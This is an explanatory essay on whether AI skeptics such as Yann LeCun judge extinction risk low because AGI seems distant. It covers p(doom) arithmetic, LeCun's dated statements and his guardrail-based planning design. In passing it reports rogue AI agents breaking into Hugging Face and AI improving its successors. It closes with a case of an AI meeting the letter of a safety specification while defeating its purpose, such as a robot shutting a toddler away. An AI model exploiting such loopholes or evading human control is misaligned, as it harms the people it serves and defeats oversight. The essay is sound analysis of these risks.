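# Do AI skeptics such as LeCun, Ng and Marcus think the risk is low because AGI is far away?

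## What would it mean for a low risk estimate to rest on distance?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Researchers disagree about when AGI will arrive and what would follow. A person's belief about the arrival date is called their timeline. Some researchers think advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. A person's stated probability of such an outcome is usually called their p(doom).

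*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists risk estimates ranging from 0% for Yann LeCun to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, two writers on AI safety. The subject reached a much wider public in September 2026. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had resigned with a warning about the leading laboratories, and that his colleague Evan Hubinger had backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%.

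Several well-known figures in the field have taken the opposite view, and three of them come up most often. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, led AI research at Meta for many years and then founded the company AMI Labs. Andrew Ng is a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, best known for criticizing large language models (LLMs), the neural networks trained to predict text that underlie today's chatbots and agents. Each has at some point expected AGI to be distant and rated the risk of AI-caused extinction as low. "Long-timeline skeptic" here means anyone who holds both beliefs.

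If skeptics think the risk is low because AGI is far away, they should become alarmed as it comes to look closer. But they may have other reasons that don't depend on when AGI arrives. They may think that engineers can design advanced AI to obey, that machines have no drive for power, or that humanity is hard to wipe out. In *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, the Los Angeles Times listed optimists' reasons, which did not include AGI being far away. It reported that optimists trust testing and monitoring, expect people to fix problems as they emerge, and point out that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world.

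Long-timeline skeptics are therefore useful for testing the claim, which many people take for granted, that estimates of AI risk depend on timelines. The claim is hard to test among worried forecasters because short timelines and high risk estimates so often occur together. When a skeptic's timeline shortens, a sharp rise in their risk estimate is evidence for the claim, and no change is evidence against it. The public skeptics have also left years of dated statements. But they are few and chose to speak, so their cases can show that one belief can change without the other, but not how often this happens.

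### What the numbers refer to

Two people who both give a p(doom) of 10% may be talking about different events. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom) and that "doom" generally covers human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Axios quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, as saying that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

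The difference between catastrophe and extinction matters most here. A catastrophe is very large harm that humanity could survive, while extinction is the death of everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calculates the probability of a catastrophe that ends in a permanent existential outcome by multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the probability of that outcome given a catastrophe. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is 30% likely, and that 1% of such catastrophes would end in extinction, would put the risk of extinction by that path at 0.3%. A journalist could present this person as a pessimist or a skeptic, depending on which number is quoted.

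Forecasting studies have to define the event in advance. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines an "existential catastrophe" as either extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the human population below one million, for at least a million years. This standard is so demanding that a disaster that killed half of humanity would not meet it if the survivors rebuilt.

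Definitions of AGI also vary. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defined it for a survey as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about "powerful AI", which exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. A person could reasonably give different dates for the two. Every risk estimate also needs an end date, which people often omit. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, one for 2100 covers several times that, and one with no date covers all of the future.

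### Breaking an estimate into its parts

Once the event and the end date are fixed, a risk estimate splits into a part about timing and a part about danger. Call the end date T. For every year t up to T, take the probability that AGI arrives in that year, multiply it by the probability of disaster by T if AGI arrives in that year, and add up the results:

P(disaster by T) = Σ P(AGI arrives in t) × P(disaster by T, given arrival in t)

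The first factor, summed over the years, is the arrival probability, or the chance that AGI exists by T. The second factor is the conditional risk, which can differ from one year to the next, so timing and danger need not be independent. The formula leaves out disasters from AI that falls short of AGI. This omission may matter little for estimates of extinction risk, but it would be a serious mistake for estimates of catastrophic risk, which need another term because people could cause catastrophes with much weaker systems.

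An estimate can be low because AGI will probably arrive after T, or because AGI would probably be safe whenever it came. It can also be low because a later arrival leaves time to prepare, in which case distance reduces the danger from AGI itself as well as the chance that it arrives by T. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) models this effect, with the probability of a catastrophic failure at launch declining gradually as safety work advances. Forecasters address it directly in Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022), which has a separate entry for each of several arrival periods between 2022 and 2099.

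Suppose two skeptics and a worried forecaster all use the same definitions and the same end date.

| Forecaster | Arrival probability | Conditional risk | Risk by the end date | Risk if AGI is certain by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic A | 10% | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| Skeptic B | 10% | 2% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Worried forecaster | 80% | 25% | 20% | 25% |

A and B have identical timelines and might sound alike in an interview. Then both learn that AGI is certain to arrive by the date. If neither changes their mind about how dangerous it would be, both estimates rise tenfold. A's estimate is now 20%, close to the worried forecaster's, while B's is 2%, the same as A's when everyone still considered A a skeptic. So even a large proportional rise in someone's estimate does not establish that distance was keeping them calm, and one has to look at how high the estimate ends up.

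B puts the risk at 0.2% and the worried forecaster puts it at 20%, a hundredfold difference. Their arrival probabilities differ by a factor of 8 and their conditional risks by a factor of 12.5, and 8 × 12.5 = 100. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so we can calculate the share of the disagreement that timelines explain as log 8 / log 100, or about 45%. A differs from the forecaster by only a factor of 10, and timelines again account for a factor of 8, so their share is log 8 / log 10, or about 90%.

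If we measured the timeline's share of the gap in percentage points, the answer would depend on which step came first. If B adopts the worried forecaster's timeline first, B's estimate rises from 0.2% to 1.6%, which closes about 7% of the 19.8-point gap. If B adopts the worried forecaster's conditional risk first, the estimate rises to 2.5%, and changing the timeline then closes the remaining 17.5 points, or 88% of the gap. The logarithmic share is the same in either order. It can't be calculated for an estimate of zero, because no finite factor separates 0% from 20%. But someone who gives AGI any chance of arriving by the date and still puts the risk at exactly zero must also put the conditional risk at zero, so distance cannot fully explain that person's estimate.

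An outsider can use the same arithmetic to set a ceiling on an unstated conditional risk, by dividing the overall estimate by the probability that AGI arrives. If a person puts the chance of extinction by 2100 below 1% and the chance of AGI by 2100 at 50%, that implies a conditional risk below 2%. This works only if both numbers refer to the same kind of AI and the same end date.

### Four tests

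The direct test is to ask what the chance of extinction would be if AGI came within five years. A would say about 20%, and B about 2%.

The question has to specify that AGI arrives early. A third skeptic might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2050, with a conditional risk of 20%, and a 60% chance of arriving between 2050 and 2100, with a conditional risk of only 1% because safety research will have matured by then. The overall risk estimate for 2100 is 2.6%. This person would say 20% if asked about the risk from AGI arriving in the next few years, but about 3.7% (2.6 divided by 70) if asked about AGI arriving at any time this century, and would then look much like B.

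Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence, however. The person may think the premise absurd and not take it seriously. They may also imagine a different kind of machine from the one they normally have in mind. A skeptic who believes that LLMs cannot become AGI has to picture either an LLM that somehow did or a sudden breakthrough of another sort, and one might be more dangerous than the other. The answers can at least be checked for coherence. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a skeptic who starts at 1% and considers a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". This skeptic would go to 3.37% on a yes and to 0.41% on a no, and the weighted average of the two is 1%. A person whose conditional answers don't average out to their stated estimate in this way has not yet thought one of the numbers through.

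The distance may also lie between AGI and a later stage of AI development. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the skeptical group gave powerful AI a median 90% chance of arriving by 2100, about the same as the worried group, but put existential catastrophe by then at 0.12%. Those two figures alone suggest that the skeptics thought the risk was low even if powerful AI arrived. They also expected a long delay before AI displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2450, against 2045 for the worried group. A question that asked only about AGI would miss that delay.

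A second test is whether a person's risk estimate changes when their timeline actually does. If A's arrival probability rises from 10% to 30% and nothing else changes, A's risk estimate should rise from 2% to 6%. If it stays at 2%, either A's conditional risk fell at the same time or the estimate never depended on the timeline. This test provides the best evidence available on public figures, who seldom answer well-defined probability questions but do revise their predictions in print.

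Its weakness is that the events that shorten a timeline also bring new safety research, new laws and new reasons for concern. Three of the six worried participants in the Rosenberg study who lowered their estimates during the project credited the new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023. A striking advance in AI thus went along with lower estimates. Rounding also hides changes. If B's arrival probability tripled, B's estimate would go from 0.2% to 0.6%, but someone who only ever says "less than 1%" would still give the same answer.

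One can also keep the timeline fixed and move the end date from 2100 to 2300, by which time A and B might both regard AGI as nearly certain. If their conditional risks stay the same, A's estimate rises towards 20% and B's levels off near 2%. Distance only delays a danger, so an estimate that is low only because of distance should rise as the end date moves later.

A longer timeline can lower the conditional risk, meaning the probability of disaster if AGI arrives, as well as the probability that it arrives. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats irreversible loss of human control as a hazard, a chance per month that the event happens if it has not happened yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of the event within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), about 11%. The longer a system is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers'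 intentions. Now suppose a steady hazard of 0.01 a *year* once AGI exists. If AGI arrives in 2040, the probability of disaster by 2100 is about 45%. If it arrives in 2090, the probability is under 10%, although the machines are no safer in any given year. Some people with long timelines may therefore give low estimates of conditional risk partly because they count only disasters before a fixed date, and a later end date would raise those estimates. A later arrival also leaves more time to prepare, which could keep the estimate low even for someone who would be frightened by AGI next year.

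Studies do not always change the date alone. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the skeptics and the worried group gave close median estimates, 30% and 40%, when asked about the next thousand years. But that question also covered a wider set of outcomes, including a 50% fall in population and very low human well-being. The agreement may come partly from the longer period and partly from the milder outcomes, and how much each contributed cannot be determined from the medians alone.

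The remaining test is to examine the reasons people give. Someone who says "we are nowhere near it" is citing distance, while someone who says "we can switch it off" is giving a different reason. Philosophers use the term "basing relation" for the relation between a belief and the reasons for which a person holds it. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, sets out several accounts of it, two of which correspond closely to the tests here. On one account, a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise the belief on losing the reason. The early-arrival question and a shifting timeline are meant to detect that disposition. On another, a belief rests on the reasons the person would offer in its defence if asked.

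Stated reasons are easy to over-interpret. People answer the question they are asked, so an interviewer who asks about progress will get an answer about progress. A reason given today may also have had no part in forming the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* discusses beliefs whose original grounds the believer has forgotten. A researcher who dismissed the danger decades ago because AGI seemed impossibly remote might now sincerely defend the same conclusion by arguing that machines will be obedient.

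Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their reasons for thinking the risk is low tended to go together. Those who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could always turn AIs off and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. The belief that AGI is too far away to worry about, which 42% accepted, also correlated highly with other beliefs in the survey. We can't tell from these correlations which belief supports which. The paper's "timelines" are the dates by which respondents *wanted* AGI, so although the experts who saw AI as a controllable tool preferred it sooner, that isn't evidence about when they expected it.

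### When either reason would be enough

All four tests can give the wrong answer when a person has two good reasons for the same belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the general problem with a table that has four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle. Either the corner legs or the centre leg could hold the table up alone. Because the table would still stand if either support were removed, neither seems to be holding it up, but it would be absurd to conclude that nothing is.

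A skeptic can be in the same position. Suppose one puts the arrival probability at 1% and the conditional risk at 1%, for an overall estimate of 0.01%, and would worry only about a risk above 1%. If they became certain that AGI would arrive, their estimate would rise to 1%, which is still not enough to worry them. If they instead came to share the worried forecaster's 25% conditional risk, it would rise to 0.25%. They would start to worry only if they changed both beliefs, which would raise the estimate to 25%. On the account that looks for a disposition to revise, their lack of concern rests on neither distance nor safety, though on a causal account it rests on both.

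The practical remedy is to ask skeptics to set aside each reason for calm in turn, and then both together. A question about early arrival removes distance. The question "Suppose AGI is a century off but will not obey us: how worried are you about the long run?" removes obedience but keeps distance. If the person stays calm both times, each reason is sufficient alone. Interviewers occasionally ask the first kind of question and hardly ever ask the second. The public record on most skeptics can therefore show that they would stay calm if AGI were near, but it provides much less evidence about whether distance alone would have kept them calm.

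The encyclopedia also describes a complication raised by the philosopher Marshall Swain. Some reasons don't currently sustain a belief but would do so if the current reasons failed. A skeptic who gives up a long timeline and promptly argues that AI will be obedient may have believed that all along, or may have adopted the argument to replace the timeline. Publication dates help distinguish these cases, because an argument that someone published while still expecting AGI to be remote is unlikely to be a late substitute for remoteness.

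To say that a person's low risk estimate depends on distance is to say that it would rise to a worrying level if AGI were close, and the tests can support or undermine that claim. It is a weaker claim that distance is among the person's reasons, since that can be true even of someone who would stay calm if AGI were close.

### Improbable, or too early to work on

Both skeptics and their critics confuse the claim that the risk is improbable with the claim that it is too early to work on it. The second claim is about how to spend time and money, so it also depends on things such as whether research done now would still be useful when AGI is near, what else the researchers could be doing, and how bad the outcome would be. Field's survey, following a classification by Yampolskiy, separates the two kinds of objection. It lists "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" as an objection about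 priority and "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" as a technical one.

Each can be true without the other. A researcher might agree with A that AGI carries a 20% risk and still decline to work on it, because nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it will be built. Conversely, B's estimate of 0.2% applied to eight billion people comes to 16 million expected deaths, and a government might well think that worth some effort now. The skeptical forecasters in the Rosenberg study often took this view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* quotes one who wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought the right policy response to the possibility of 60% of humanity dying would be the same whether the chance was 1% or 25%.

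Timelines also affect the two judgments differently. An estimate of probability depends on the whole range of possible arrival dates, each weighted by its conditional risk, whereas the early dates alone can be enough to decide priority. *AGI x-risk timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a 10% chance of AGI within ten years already makes the problem urgent, and that planning around the median date means gambling with a great many lives. A person could accept this and keep a median of 2070. But the argument needs a substantial conditional risk, and the post acknowledges that the probability of doom given AGI at that time also matters. At B's 2%, a 10% chance of early AGI is much less urgent.

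Respondents do not separate how far away AGI is from how dangerous it would be very well. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% must have agreed with both. Perhaps they were thinking of catastrophic risks from nearer dangers, or meant that some specialists should worry so that everyone else need not. Either way, a skeptic who says that AGI is too far off to worry about has not said how dangerous it would be. The remark is consistent with both A's 20% and B's 2%, so a critic who takes it as a forecast of safety is assuming an estimate the skeptic has not given.

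## Has Yann LeCun's risk estimate moved with his timeline?

For more than ten years, LeCun has told interviewers when he expects human-level AI and how dangerous he thinks it would be. If he thinks the risk is low because human-level AI is far away, his risk estimate should have risen as the date he expected came closer.

In about 2015, LeCun came close to predicting this himself. A commenter in an online forum thread, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("unfriendly AI"), summarized a video in which LeCun said that human-level AI was not near and agreed with Elon Musk that there would be important issues once it was. According to the summary, he thought people should discuss these issues but not yet act on them, because there was some risk, but less than the public believed. Another commenter named LeCun, Ng and Yoshua Bengio as outspoken researchers who called the risk overhyped and mostly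 argued that the technology was not imminent. These are strangers' paraphrases, and "important issues" may not have meant extinction. Still, they describe someone who admitted some risk and expected it to matter more when AGI was close.

In April 2017 LeCun said machines that could match human intelligence were decades away. Castellanos (2017), in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*, added that the Hollywood idea of nefarious robots attacking humanity was "even less probable". Anyone who thinks a takeover requires human-level AI would have to agree, since a takeover can't be more likely than the technology it needs. We can therefore infer little from the remark about how dangerous he thought AGI would be.

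### The 2023 interviews

By 2023 he was also giving reasons for low risk that did not depend on his timeline. At a press event in Paris in June, he said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, though he expected this to take many years and possibly decades. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported that he called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He said that people who feared a takeover were projecting human nature onto machines. He also said that people could switch off the data centre that an AI ran in, and that if a design looked unsafe, "you just don't build it".

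LeCun gave both kinds of reason in an interview from the same year, TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He said there was "certainly no existential risk with current AI systems", which does not rule out risk from future ones. When the interviewer then asked why he was so sure that the technology would not threaten the world, LeCun mentioned that nobody had a good design for a superintelligent system yet, but most of his answer was about engineering. He said developers could hard-wire objectives that a system would be unable to violate.

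He also explained why he and Geoffrey Hinton disagreed. LeCun said Hinton thought LLMs were smarter than he himself did and was more optimistic that they would lead to human-level AI. Hinton had therefore decided that superintelligence was worth worrying about, assuming that a more intelligent entity would want to take over. LeCun called that assumption "just wrong". He rejected Hinton's view of the danger as well as his timeline, which suggests that his own calm did not rest only on human-level AI being far away.

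AGI's distance was more prominent in LeCun's interview with the Financial Times that October. PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* covered the interview as an argument against early regulation. Business Insider quoted him as saying that the debate on existential risk was "very premature" until someone had a design for a system that could rival a cat at learning. He also said that human-level intelligence still needed several conceptual breakthroughs. Business Insider linked the low risk to the distance, writing that he thought AI companies were over-optimistic about AGI and that fears of extinction were overblown "as a result". But in the quotation itself, LeCun calls the debate premature without saying that the danger is improbable.

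### How far has his date moved?

LeCun usually describes the distance to human-level AI in stages. In a February 2023 post, reproduced in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024), he wrote that AI would have to reach the level of a cat and a dog before it reached the level of a human, and that "we are nowhere near that". In December 2023 he wrote on LinkedIn that AGI would "clearly" not arrive in the next five years, according to DailyAI's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun argues that AGI is far from imminent* (2023). At the Hudson Forum in 2024 he said "years to decades".

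His shortest estimate comes from a talk summarized in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, in which he was optimistic that human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years. He expected it to come from something other than today's LLMs and recommended JEPA, an architecture he proposed in 2022 that learns to predict abstract representations of the world.

Some of this apparent change from the "decades" of 2017 is just time passing. Someone who believed in 2017 that AGI would arrive in 2037 would say "ten years" in 2027 without having changed their mind, so we need to compare the predicted dates. If "decades" means at least twenty years, the 2017 remark puts AGI in 2037 or later. A talk about JEPA cannot be older than 2022, so five to ten years from it is between 2027 and 2036. LeCun's expected date has therefore probably moved closer, but the shift could be anywhere from one year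 to several decades.

There is no sign that LeCun's timeline shortened between 2023 and 2026. In December 2023 he ruled out AGI before the end of 2028. At Sciences Po, a university in Paris, on 16 September 2026, he said that an intelligence superior to ours would probably emerge eventually but not in the next three years, as Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reported. The earliest date he allows is now about nine months later, in September 2029, although this may only reflect the difference between matching human intelligence and exceeding it. Both dates are minimums, and he did not say in either case when he expects the technology.

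LeCun's estimate of "five to ten years" is for a different kind of machine from LLMs, one that his own company is trying to build, and it also assumes that the research succeeds. He has become no more hopeful about LLMs. He told the news agency AFP in February 2025 that scaling them up would not produce human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. In December that year he said on a podcast, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), that training LLMs harder was "just never going to work" as a path to superintelligence. The following April, he told an audience at Brown University (2026) that an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars invested was counting on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence, and that this was "complete BS".

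### What he said in autumn 2026

By the autumn of 2026, many more people were asking LeCun about extinction, after Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with his warning and OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. LeCun had already told Axios in May that predictions of extinction were "extremely destructive", partly because some high-school students had read them and become depressed (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026).

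At Sciences Po, LeCun considered widespread cyberattacks or bioterrorism directed by a superhuman AI unrealistic in the short term, and he thought LLMs were too limited to endanger humanity. In an interview two weeks later, he didn't limit his view to the short term. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline applies "zero concerns" to extinction, but in the article the phrase is about the recent incidents with rogue agents, which he blamed on poor human oversight and system design.

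In Seoul on 12 October he combined the two approaches. Park (박, 2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, quoted him as saying that an AI takeover was science fiction and that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity. He added that developing AI was safer than building jets, given proper safety standards. AI was advancing gradually in many fields, he said, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and dominate people.

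| When he spoke | On the arrival of human-level AI | On the danger |
|---|---|---|
| About 2015 | Not near | Some risk, but less than the public thinks |
| April 2017 | Decades away | A robot attack is even less probable |
| June 2023 | Many years away, but certain | "Preposterously ridiculous" |
| October 2023 | Needs several conceptual breakthroughs | The debate is "very premature" |
| December 2023 | Not in the next five years | No statement |
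| Talk in 2022 or later | Possibly within five to ten years | Future systems will have built-in guardrails |
| September 2026 | Superior intelligence probable eventually, but not in the next three years | Catastrophe is unrealistic in the short term |
| October 2026 | Current AI is not smart enough | Not worried "at all" |

### Does the record show that distance is not the reason?

Between 2015 and 2026, LeCun's expected date for AGI moved somewhat closer, and he went from admitting some risk to having no worry at all. If he had thought the risk was low because AGI was far away, his risk estimate should have risen. This is evidence that his estimate is based on something else, but there are several reasons to treat that evidence with caution.

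LeCun gives almost no numbers in these interviews, so a very small estimate could have risen tenfold and he could still call the danger "preposterously ridiculous". He also has a motive to sound more certain than he is. He believes that predictions of extinction are making teenagers depressed, so he may be reluctant to add that there is a small chance. He told TIME that working at Meta coloured his opinion "to some extent", and he now runs a company that competes with the LLM developers.

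In October 2024, according to Mind Matters, a Wall Street Journal reporter asked LeCun whether AIs would soon become powerful enough to be a hazard, and he called that "complete B.S." Because the question was about the near future, he could have been rejecting the hazard itself or only the claim that it would come soon.

The most serious problem is that the shorter timeline applies to a kind of AI he already considers safe. He expects human-level AI to come from systems with built-in guardrails. If he thinks such systems would pose almost no risk once built, expecting them ten years sooner barely changes his overall risk estimate. In that case, the record is good evidence that he is calm about the AGI he expects, but much weaker evidence of how he would react if AGI arrived early by a route he considers hopeless.

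The closest LeCun has come to giving a number is a comparison. In September 2026 Axios reported that he thinks any guess at p(doom) is a wild one, but that it is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Axios gives neither the date nor the occasion of the remark, so it can't be placed in the table. The remark also sets no end date, and humanity might survive a nuclear holocaust. As an illustration, suppose someone puts the chance of nuclear holocaust this century at 5% and takes "a lot less likely" to mean at most a fifth as likely. Their p(doom) is then at most 1%. If they also think AGI is 90% likely this century, their implied risk conditional on AGI is at most about 1.1%. A lower estimate of nuclear risk would reduce both figures. In March 2024 LeCun told Lex Fridman that concentrated power through proprietary AI was "a much bigger danger than everything else" (Lex Fridman Podcast,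 *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Rankings like these show what he would worry about first, but not how likely he thinks it is.

LeCun's p(doom) has no end date, and he has said that machines will without question outsmart people eventually. Over an unlimited period, his probability that such machines arrive is therefore close to 100%, so his p(doom) can be low only if he thinks they would pose little risk once they arrived. The distance of AGI could explain the low figure only if he had the next few decades in mind and didn't say so. Some of his statements do have such a limit, including the one at Sciences Po. But his claim that a takeover is a projection of human nature onto machines has no time limit, and neither does his remark that he isn't worried "at all".

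### Which of his reasons would survive the arrival of AGI?

Several of LeCun's arguments depend on AGI being far away. "Current AI is not smart enough to control humanity" would stop being true once someone built an AI that was. The same goes for his statement that today's systems pose no existential risk, and for his view that the debate is premature while nobody can design a system that learns as well as a cat. His argument that LLMs are a dead end would be wrong if an LLM became AGI. If another architecture got there, the argument would still be correct but would no longer be a reason to think the risk is low.

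"You just don't build it" also works only before the machine exists. It requires developers to recognize the danger in advance, and all of them to hold back.

Two of LeCun's reasons for thinking the risk is low don't depend on when AGI arrives. He thinks developers can build in limits that a system cannot break, and he thinks intelligence brings no desire to dominate. He could be wrong about either. He was already making both arguments in 2023, when he still expected AGI to be many years away, so he can't have adopted them to replace a long timeline he had given up.

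His comparison with aviation contains both kinds of reason. In Paris he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. This explains why nobody can describe the safety measures yet, but it will stop applying once there is a design. The analogy also suggests that engineers could make AI extremely reliable, as they eventually did with turbojets. That took decades of refinement, however, and TIME's editors added a note that the trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. Engineers could learn from each crash because the rest of the world survived it. The analogy therefore holds only if AI's early failures are small, since extinction would leave nobody to learn from it.

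According to a March 2024 blog post by the software company Lokad, LeCun argues that the doomsday scenario requires AGI to be an event, a moment when one system is so far ahead of everything else that it can take over. He expects no such moment, because capabilities improve step by step. He was answering a particular fear, which he attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky in the TIME interview, that someone will switch on a superintelligent system with a slight mistake in it and immediately lose control. If systems reach the level of a cat and then a dog, people can test each stage and correct its faults before the next. Rival systems will also be nearly as capable as the leader and could help contain it.

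This argument would still apply once AGI arrives, because it is about the pace of progress. A person could believe in gradual progress and expect AGI in 2030. But the argument depends on people having enough time between the stages, and two of LeCun's own claims give reason to doubt that they will. On the December 2025 podcast he maintained that the hardest problem in AI is reaching the level of a dog, not the level of a human. If so, progress from dog level to human level could be the fastest stage, and people would need time most then. In Seoul he said that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, but he made exceptions for mathematics and software. Developers use software to build AI, so an advance there could speed up progress in every other field. Axios describes this route when it lists AI systems improving their successors among the feared paths to disaster. Even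 if no single system pulls ahead, people could gradually lose control to a large number of them.

LeCun's record fits the skeptic who would put the risk at about 2% if AGI were certain better than the one who would put it at 20%, at least for the kind of AGI he expects. He still constantly argues that AGI is far away, especially when discussing LLMs. But Alliancy reported that he thinks only an AI superior to humans could bring about the dangers Amodei describes, and its writer pointed out that the world models LeCun intends to build seem to be the ones to worry about. LeCun is trying to bring those systems closer, so his calm about them must come mainly from his belief that engineers can make them obey.

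## Would an AI built around fixed objectives stay under control?

LeCun's belief that engineers can make AI obey depends on a particular design, which he now calls objective-driven AI. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, described a system that predicts the consequences of its possible actions and chooses those with the lowest cost. LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a talk at MIT, called the fixed parts of the cost that are meant to keep the system safe "guardrails".

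A perception module turns sensor readings into a description of the current state of the world. A world model predicts how that state would change if the system took a given action. The intrinsic cost module gives each state a number, which is high for states the designers want the system to avoid. Later training cannot change this module. A second cost module, the critic, learns to estimate how much intrinsic cost a state will lead to later. The actor proposes a sequence of actions and revises it to minimize the predicted total cost. The system also has a short-term memory and a configurator, which adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

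Let s[t] be the predicted state at step t, a[t] the action taken then, and C the sum of the intrinsic cost and the critic's estimate. Let G_k be a number that is above zero whenever a state breaks guardrail k. The planning problem is then:

Choose a[0], …, a[T−1] to minimise C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]),

where s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]),

and G_k(s[t]) ≤ 0 for every guardrail k at every step t.

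The system carries out only the first action or first few, then observes the world again and makes a new plan. Engineers call this model-predictive control and have used versions of it since the 1950s. LeCun's version differs in that the system learns its world model and part of its cost function from data.

### A robot carrying tea

Suppose a household robot has to carry a cup of hot tea to someone on the sofa, and a toddler is sitting on the floor in between. The robot loses one point for every second until the tea arrives. A guardrail forbids bringing hot liquid within a metre of a child. The actor proposes walking straight across the room, which takes 8 seconds. The world model predicts that in the fourth second the cup will pass half a metre from the toddler, so the actor discards the plan. Going round behind the sofa takes 14 seconds and keeps the cup far enough away. The robot takes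 a step along that route, looks again and replans. If the toddler has since crawled behind the sofa, the robot needs a third route, or has to wait if there isn't one.

LeCun has described guardrails in two ways, and only one of them guarantees this behaviour. He told TIME that a system with hard-wired objectives "by construction, cannot produce an output that does not abide by the guardrails". That makes them strict limits, as in the formula above. In the MIT slides, however, guardrails are costs that the planner minimises together with the cost of the task. Suppose that passing close to the toddler adds 5 points. The direct route then totals 13 points, compared with 14 for going round, so the robot takes the direct route. If the penalty is 10 points, the direct route totals 18 and the robot goes round. A penalty works only if it exceeds what the system could gain by incurring it, and nobody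 knows how much a superintelligent system might gain.

The design in the 2022 paper has a related gap. The configurator sets the weight on each cost term, including those that training cannot alter, so it could switch off one of these fixed terms by setting its weight to zero. Designers could close both gaps by making the guardrails strict limits that the configurator cannot change.

The safety claim is strongest in that form. The planner would reject a forbidden plan every time, however well the plan did the task and however cleverly a user phrased the request. LLMs offer no such guarantee. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training only makes acceptable answers more likely. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) said this is because they "mimic behaviors from the training set". In the MIT slides he calculated that if each token has a probability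 e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of 0.1% per token, a 1,000-token answer would be correct only 37% of the time. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, so it is too pessimistic about any model that can correct its errors. But LeCun's contrast between planners and LLMs doesn't depend on the formula. At Brown University he said that almost none of today's agentic systems could predict the outcomes of their actions, and a system that can't predict an outcome can't reject an action because of it.

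This argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. If a planner cannot output a plan that its guardrails reject, that holds whenever the planner is built. According to Digital Watch, LeCun described future systems as safe by construction in the same talk where he suggested that human-level AI might be five to ten years away. But the guarantee covers only the plans that the guardrails reject, so a harmful plan that they accept still goes ahead.

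### Can anyone write the guardrails?

LeCun told TIME that designing guardrails was less difficult than people claimed because it resembled designing laws. In his MIT slides, he adds that people already know how to set objectives for "human and superhuman entities", presumably meaning organisations such as companies.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, draws the opposite lesson from the law. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he points out that companies hire lawyers to find loopholes and that legislators have to keep patching the laws. He imagines an AI with a main goal G and a safety specification S that only approximates what people want. If the AI can easily achieve G without violating any interpretation of S, there is no problem. If achieving both is difficult, the AI has to search harder and is likely to find a plan that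 obeys the letter of S but defeats its purpose. The tea robot, for example, could keep the cup a metre from the toddler by first shutting the toddler in the hall.

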